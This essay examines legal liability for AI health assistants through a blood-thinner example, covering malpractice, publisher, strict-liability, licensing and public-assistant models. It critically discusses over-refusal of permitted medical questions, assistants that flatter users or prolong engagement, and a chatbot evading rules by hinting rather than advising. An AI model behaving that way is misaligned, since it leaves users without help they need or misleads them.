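*Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The researchers interviewed 24 experts in health technology, policy, ethics and clinical care, and read over 100 American policy documents. At first the experts agreed on very little. One health policy professor doubted that the public would ever see harm from a chatbot in the same way as harm from a bad medicine. But every interviewee accepted that some chatbots resemble over-the-counter drugs and others resemble nutritional supplements. Because chatbots also behave like services, the researchers added primary care doctors and yoga instructors as comparisons.

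The scheme depends mainly on what the tool guarantees. A drug or a primary care doctor offers relief for a specific condition, while a supplement or a yoga class offers healthy people a general benefit they may never get. The last column below applies the scheme to the blood-thinner question, which Cooper and colleagues did not consider.

| The assistant is like | Risks the experts ranked highest | What the company would owe the woman |
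|---|---|---|
| A primary care doctor | Unsafe or ineffective help, unequal access | A sound answer, or a referral that actually gets her to someone who can give one |
| An over-the-counter drug | The same | An answer tested for people like her, and a label that tells her when not to rely on it |
| A supplement or a yoga instructor | Replacing clinical care or people's care of themselves, and giving a rosy picture of mental illness | Honest information about its limits, and a design that discourages her from using it instead of her prescriber |

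If the assistant is like a primary care doctor, the company is responsible for the advice itself. If it is like a yoga instructor, a wrong answer is hardly the company's main fault. With tools like this, the experts worried less about whether they work than about people using them when they needed a clinician, and most thought adults should be responsible for their own choices once they had full information.

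The scheme has the same weakness as device law, because a company can reduce its duties by guaranteeing less. The supplement and yoga comparisons also assume generally healthy users. That assumption does not hold for a woman who takes a blood thinner, and an assistant with access to her chart has that information. None of the experts described a tool as responsibly designed if its makers could not explain how it helps people. The study's example of a tool without such an explanation was ordinary ChatGPT used to relieve stress.

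### A reasonable doctor

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) recommends extending physicians' malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance. It argues that teaching the public to check AI answers puts the burden on people who are poorly equipped to recognize a mistake that is fluently written.

This standard would demand a lot from the assistant. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of liability rules in health care, takes the conscientious average doctor as the usual standard. That doctor would find out which drug the woman takes and why, check her kidney function and ask what the dentist has planned. For a simple extraction, the doctor would probably tell her to keep taking the drug. The assistant's reply would be a breach unless the planned surgery justified a pause. Like a doctor, a company could strengthen its defence by showing that its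 model follows clinical guidelines, although this does not guarantee a win.

It is less obvious whether a court should judge one reply or the assistant's overall record. Suppose competent doctors gave dangerous advice on a medical question 2 times in 100 and the assistant did so once in 100. Patients would be safer asking the assistant. If a court judged the assistant by its overall record, a patient harmed by a bad answer would get nothing, although a doctor who gave the same answer would have to pay. Malpractice law judges doctors one decision at a time, and a good record does not excuse a careless mistake.

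The FDA has floated the idea of testing generative devices much as examiners test doctors. *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes this as a comparison with average clinicians. Such a test assesses a device's overall record, which makes sense when a regulator is deciding whether a product may go on sale. It works less well in an injury suit, where the court has to decide about one patient.

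### A careful publisher

AI companies' terms of service describe something closer to a reference book. Under Google's terms, its assistant's medical content is for information only, according to Chua and colleagues' summary. The free-speech argument that three advocacy groups made against the FTC's accuracy proposal also supports this comparison.

A careful publisher checks its general statements and corrects errors it learns about, but does not owe each reader advice suited to her case. Under this standard, a chatbot would have to describe general practice accurately, for example that most patients keep taking blood thinners for a simple tooth extraction. It would not have to look at the user's chart or ask what her dentist had planned. American courts have mostly declined to impose even this much on book publishers, so a duty to be accurate would improve the user's position.

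Comparing a chatbot to a publisher works for a question such as what a blood thinner does. It works much less well for advice drawn from a user's own medical record, because a publisher can check a page before printing it, while a chatbot writes its reply only after the user asks. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich drew a related distinction in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The court reasoned that the summaries combine and rewrite sources into new statements instead of pointing readers to them. The ruling is preliminary and contested, and it concerned false claims about publishers, not medical harm, but *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* argues that the reasoning applies to every health answer a chatbot writes.

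The same company could therefore have to meet a publisher's standard of care for one reply and an adviser's for the next. That would be awkward to administer, but courts already draw a similar distinction between a doctor's newspaper column and the same doctor's treatment of patients.

### A reasonable AI system

A court could also compare the assistant with other assistants. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott argued that when a computer takes over a person's work, the law should judge its actions by the negligence standard that applies to people. He proposed that once computers become reliably safer than people, they should set the standard for people too.

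Whether medicine has reached that point is disputed. In his book *A Giant Leap*, the physician Robert Wachter predicts that doctors who use AI will provide the highest tier of care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA article, disagrees where the work is mainly thinking. The article appears on the website of Khosla Ventures, which has an interest in the answer as an early investor in OpenAI. But the study by Wu and colleagues also found that, on written cases, many AI systems outscored doctors who had AI help. If AI alone does give better advice, the average doctor would be too low a standard for an assistant.

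The woman's case would be fairly simple to test. Experts could put her question, with her chart, to the other assistants on sale at the time. If nine out of ten told her to keep taking the drug until she spoke to her prescriber, the one that told her to stop would fall short of the standard. Companies would have to preserve their old models for this test, and they have little reason to do so unless a law or a court requires it.

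Measuring a chatbot against the *best* available system raises the question of who can get that system. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) describes how doctors may be liable for trusting a wrong AI recommendation and also for ignoring an accurate tool. AI companies could face a similar bind. If a company gave free users a small, cheap model and subscribers a better one, the woman's lawyers would ask why a question about a blood thinner did not go to the better model.

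The whole industry may also make the same mistake. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The companies' rules for developers are some evidence against them. Chua and colleagues report that Anthropic requires developers who use its models for health care to have a qualified professional review the output, and that OpenAI bars its partner developers from giving tailored medical advice. Yet no professional reviews what the companies' own assistants tell the public. A company could fairly reply that it imposes these rules because it cannot supervise what its customers build, but that does not show that patients don't need the review.

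### What a precaution is worth

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Hand set out a test for deciding which precautions reasonable care requires. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose with nobody aboard. Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

$$B < P \times L$$

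When a precaution would remove only part of the risk, P is the reduction in probability that it brings.

Suppose an AI company is considering adding a warning to replies about pausing blood thinners, telling users to go to an emergency department at once if they notice sudden weakness, numbness or trouble speaking. In this example, which uses invented figures, a million users a year have such a conversation. The warning would get 50 people who are having a stroke to hospital in time, and each would avoid harm worth $400,000 (L). The reduction in probability (P) is therefore 50 in a million, or 0.005%, and P × L is $20 per conversation.

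Writing and testing the warning would cost $1 million, or $1 per conversation. The warning would also send 5,000 people who were not having a stroke to hospital, at $2,000 each, which adds $10 per conversation. The test still requires the warning at this total burden of $11. It would no longer do so if needless visits reached 9,500, or just under one conversation in a hundred.

The company might instead show the warning only to users who mention a symptom:

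| | In every such reply | Only when the user mentions a symptom |
|---|---|---|
| People with strokes who get help in time | 50 | 40 |
| Harm avoided | $20 million | $16 million |
| Needless emergency visits | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of those visits | $10 million | $2 million |
| Writing and testing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Net gain | $9 million | $13 million |

Extending the warning from the smaller group to everyone would prevent $4 million of harm to 10 more people, but would cause 4,000 more needless visits, costing $8 million. So the test requires only the narrow warning. Any of those 10 people who sued over the missing broad warning would lose, which is harsh. The result also depends heavily on the figures. If each stroke caused $1 million of harm instead of $400,000, the broad warning would prevent another $10 million of harm and the company would have to warn everyone.

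Real companies could not fill in this table today, because they rarely learn what happens to users after a conversation. A court would also tend to hear from the person who had a stroke but not from the 4,000 people who spent an evening in a waiting room. In its comments to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency to consider the harm from directing patients to care they do not need as well as the harm from failing to direct them to care they do need. The Chamber represents companies that would benefit from a looser rule, but it is right that both errors should count.

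The original reply is an easier case because replacing "stop" with "keep taking it until you have spoken to your prescriber" costs the company almost nothing and requires only a phone call from most users.

### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued that companies entrusted with personal data should be "information fiduciaries", who must act in their users' interests much as doctors and lawyers do. Under that standard, the assistant would not be allowed to steer the woman towards a sponsor's product, flatter her, or add cautions that protect only the company.

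One danger is that companies may profit from keeping people in conversation. A former startup founder told Cooper and colleagues that this happened in social media, where companies made their products free so that everyone could use them, sold advertisements to pay for them, and then needed people to spend more time on them. He had not seen this in digital health products but thought it could happen. An assistant designed to prolong conversations might keep discussing the woman's worries when it should tell her to ring the dentist.

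Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with users'. A doctor in private practice also earns money from patients, so such a conflict does not make a duty of loyalty impossible. The bigger limitation for the woman is that a loyal assistant could still confuse two drugs and give her the same bad advice, so she would need a duty of care as well.

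### Paying without fault, and protection from suit

Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether the company acted reasonably. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue the makers in federal court. Careful testing would then be no defence to the woman's claim. Supporters say the company is best placed to find new precautions and can spread the cost of injuries across all its users.

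The opposite proposal is to protect companies that meet set requirements. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on misdiagnosis by generative AI, argues that liability should rise as meaningful human review falls away, but also proposes an eight-part safe harbour, a set of conditions that limits legal exposure, to preserve incentives to innovate. General assistants would be at the top of that liability scale, since nobody reviews their replies. An early version of California's SB 813 (2025) would have given AI developers a defence in injury suits if an approved private body had certified their models.

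American device law shows how such protection works. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in Riegel's artery, and the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of the catheter blocked most state-law suits over its safety. Such a rule gives the company certainty but leaves the injured patient without compensation. If an assistant passed a test on blood thinners and then gave the woman a wrong answer to a question the test didn't cover, she would be in the same position as Riegel.

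This is worse for assistants than for catheters because the company may have already replaced the certified model. A narrower version would treat a pass as evidence of care that the woman could rebut, and would stop counting it once the company knew of a dangerous error. Congress took another approach to childhood vaccines in 1986, shielding manufacturers from most suits but setting up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault.

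### A licence for the model

Several health policy scholars would treat the software as a practitioner. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA's device framework has mostly dealt with narrow, well-defined tools, while language models now support diagnosis and treatment broadly. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe without human approval.

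*FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, from CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, describes a licensing proposal in which a developer would get a licence for its base model, and the licensing authority would define what the model may do and set minimum performance. Digital boards would handle complaints. According to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the boards could put a model on probation, demand a patch, or revoke its licence, and would publish a database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for high-risk functions or under a restricted licence, while the developer would be liable for lower-risk functions that the model performs more independently.

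Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* notes that Alon Bergman, Ezekiel Emanuel and Wachter support the idea, particularly for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without supervision.

A digital board could decide that advice on stopping blood thinners requires a clinician. The assistant would then have to refer the woman's question to one. If it told her to stop anyway, she could complain to the board. Unlike an injury suit, her complaint would not have to wait until she was harmed, and it could lead the board to order a correction that protected every other user.

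But the proposal assumes a clinic, where somebody can supervise the model. The woman at home in the evening has no supervisor, and providing one would be expensive. If 300 million people a week each had one health conversation and a clinician spent one minute checking each, the work would take 5 million hours a week, or 125,000 clinicians working full time. That is equal to about one in eight practising American doctors, though the users are spread across the world. Bills in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts have proposed real-time supervision or continuous monitoring for mental health AI, according to *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of state legislation. Checking only the replies that recommend changing a prescription would cost far less.

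A licence would also have to be compulsory, as in North Carolina's chatbot bill. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that once operated in over 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute this partly to the FDA's uncertainty about how to regulate it and partly to competition from language-model tools that never sought approval. A voluntary licence could similarly put companies that apply at a disadvantage to those that don't.

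### Refusals and people without a doctor

The main objection to strict duties is that they may make assistants less useful. A company that has to pay for harmful answers, but earns little extra from helpful ones, can lower its costs by refusing to answer. Because companies have no general duty to help, "I can't advise on medication" would be the safest reply for the company, even though it could endanger a woman who has no regular doctor and stops her medication on her own.

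Advice to see a professional can delay care and erode trust where shortages put professionals out of reach, as Galatzan, Dudding and Johnson (2026) point out in *Closing the Solidarity Gap Requires Closing the Accountability Gap for Patient-Facing AI*. In *CARE*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about reproductive health tools, noting that acting on a tool's guidance takes money, literacy, trust and social safety, which many users lack. In their study of 12 people, the same design features helped some users and hindered others. The study was small, but it suggests that one fixed reply, such as "ask your doctor", will not be equally safe for everybody.

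These are good reasons to write the duties carefully, but they hardly justify having none. People without a doctor are also the least likely to have someone who can catch a wrong answer. Chua and colleagues write that the risks of errors now fall "almost entirely" on consumers. Google's terms cap its liability at $500 or 125% of the previous year's fees, whichever is greater, which would cover little of the cost of treating a stroke.

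An answer can be both useful and safe. Besides telling the woman not to stop the drug yet, the assistant could suggest that she ask a pharmacist, who will usually answer without an appointment or a fee. No reasonable standard would make the company liable for that reply in an ordinary case. A regulator could also count needless refusals as failures when it tests an assistant. Courts would find it harder to hold companies responsible for those refusals, because people who get no answer seldom sue.

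Nobody appears to have compared the same assistant under strict and light rules, so the number of answers that stricter rules would eliminate is unknown. The risk of losing answers is smallest if the strict duties cover only a short list of dangerous subjects, such as stopping a prescribed drug, and leave out questions about sleep or sore muscles. But companies may then design around the boundary instead of reducing the danger to patients, a problem the Chamber raises about the FDA's risk grid. For example, a chatbot might describe how other patients pause a drug without quite telling the user to do it.

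### Who wants developers to pay

Doctors' groups have campaigned hardest to make developers responsible. After the provider groups commented to the FDA in October 2026, as Vaidya reported, the American Medical Association published a brief that gives physicians, developers and health-care organisations separate responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the brief's argument that doctors should not have to stand between patients and tools whose design they do not control.

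*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the association also called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to be required to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals generally agree that developers should monitor their systems, but the association would also hold hospitals responsible when they require doctors to use a particular product.

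AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk. The parties split in much the same way over an earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices, which drew more than 100 responses. MedTech Dive reported that patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements.

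The debate over the standard of care is mostly about tools that clinicians use, and each group in it wants others to bear more of the liability. Galatzan and colleagues explain that doctors and nurses feel exposed because organisations decide to adopt AI, but the law still holds mainly the individual licence holder responsible when something goes wrong. In an Alabama wrongful death case over software that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

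A general assistant's terms take the same approach but put the user in the doctor's place. That is much harder to justify, because the woman lacks a doctor's training to overrule the software. Compulsory insurance would help her more than most of the doctors' other proposals, because a court can award damages against a company like Character Technologies, but there may be little left to collect if the company goes bankrupt.

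### Publicly run assistants

Governments could also offer their own assistants. In July and August 2025, England's National Health Service and the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid announced plans for AI assistants. The American tools would help people check symptoms, find care and book appointments. The English one would also let patients refer themselves to services, connect wearable devices and get instant advice on non-urgent problems.

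Chua and colleagues argue for such assistants. They propose starting with low-risk administrative tasks, closely monitoring a recruited group of users, and adding medical functions as the evidence improves. The assistant would have to pass high-stakes questions to a human clinician, and developers, providers and health systems would share liability. Private companies could join by submitting to the same oversight. Chua and colleagues cite Germany's system for health apps, in which the regulator reviews an app within three months and can then allow a 12-month trial. All three have a professional interest in the idea, since Bettina McMahon runs Healthdirect Australia, the country's public health advice service, and the other two founded a firm that advises on AI governance.

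Unlike a warning, a public assistant could recognise that the woman was asking about stopping a blood thinner and connect her to a pharmacist or nurse who works for the same service and can see the same record. The health service is also likely to learn if she has a stroke, and could use that information to correct the assistant.

Persuading people to use it would be harder. Chua and colleagues want to encourage companies to seek approval by making approved assistants the only route to reimbursement, specialist referral and connected clinical data. The data part of that plan conflicts with US law, which lets patients send their records to almost any app. Congress would have to restrict that right, or the government would have to rely on payment and referrals alone. Chua and colleagues accept that many people will keep using unapproved assistants because they are convenient.

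A public assistant might also be harder to sue. In England the health service already owes its patients a duty of care. An American injured by a federal assistant, however, would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for government employees' negligence but not for strict liability. The act also bars claims over decisions that involve policy judgment, and the government could argue that choosing how cautious to make the assistant was such a decision.
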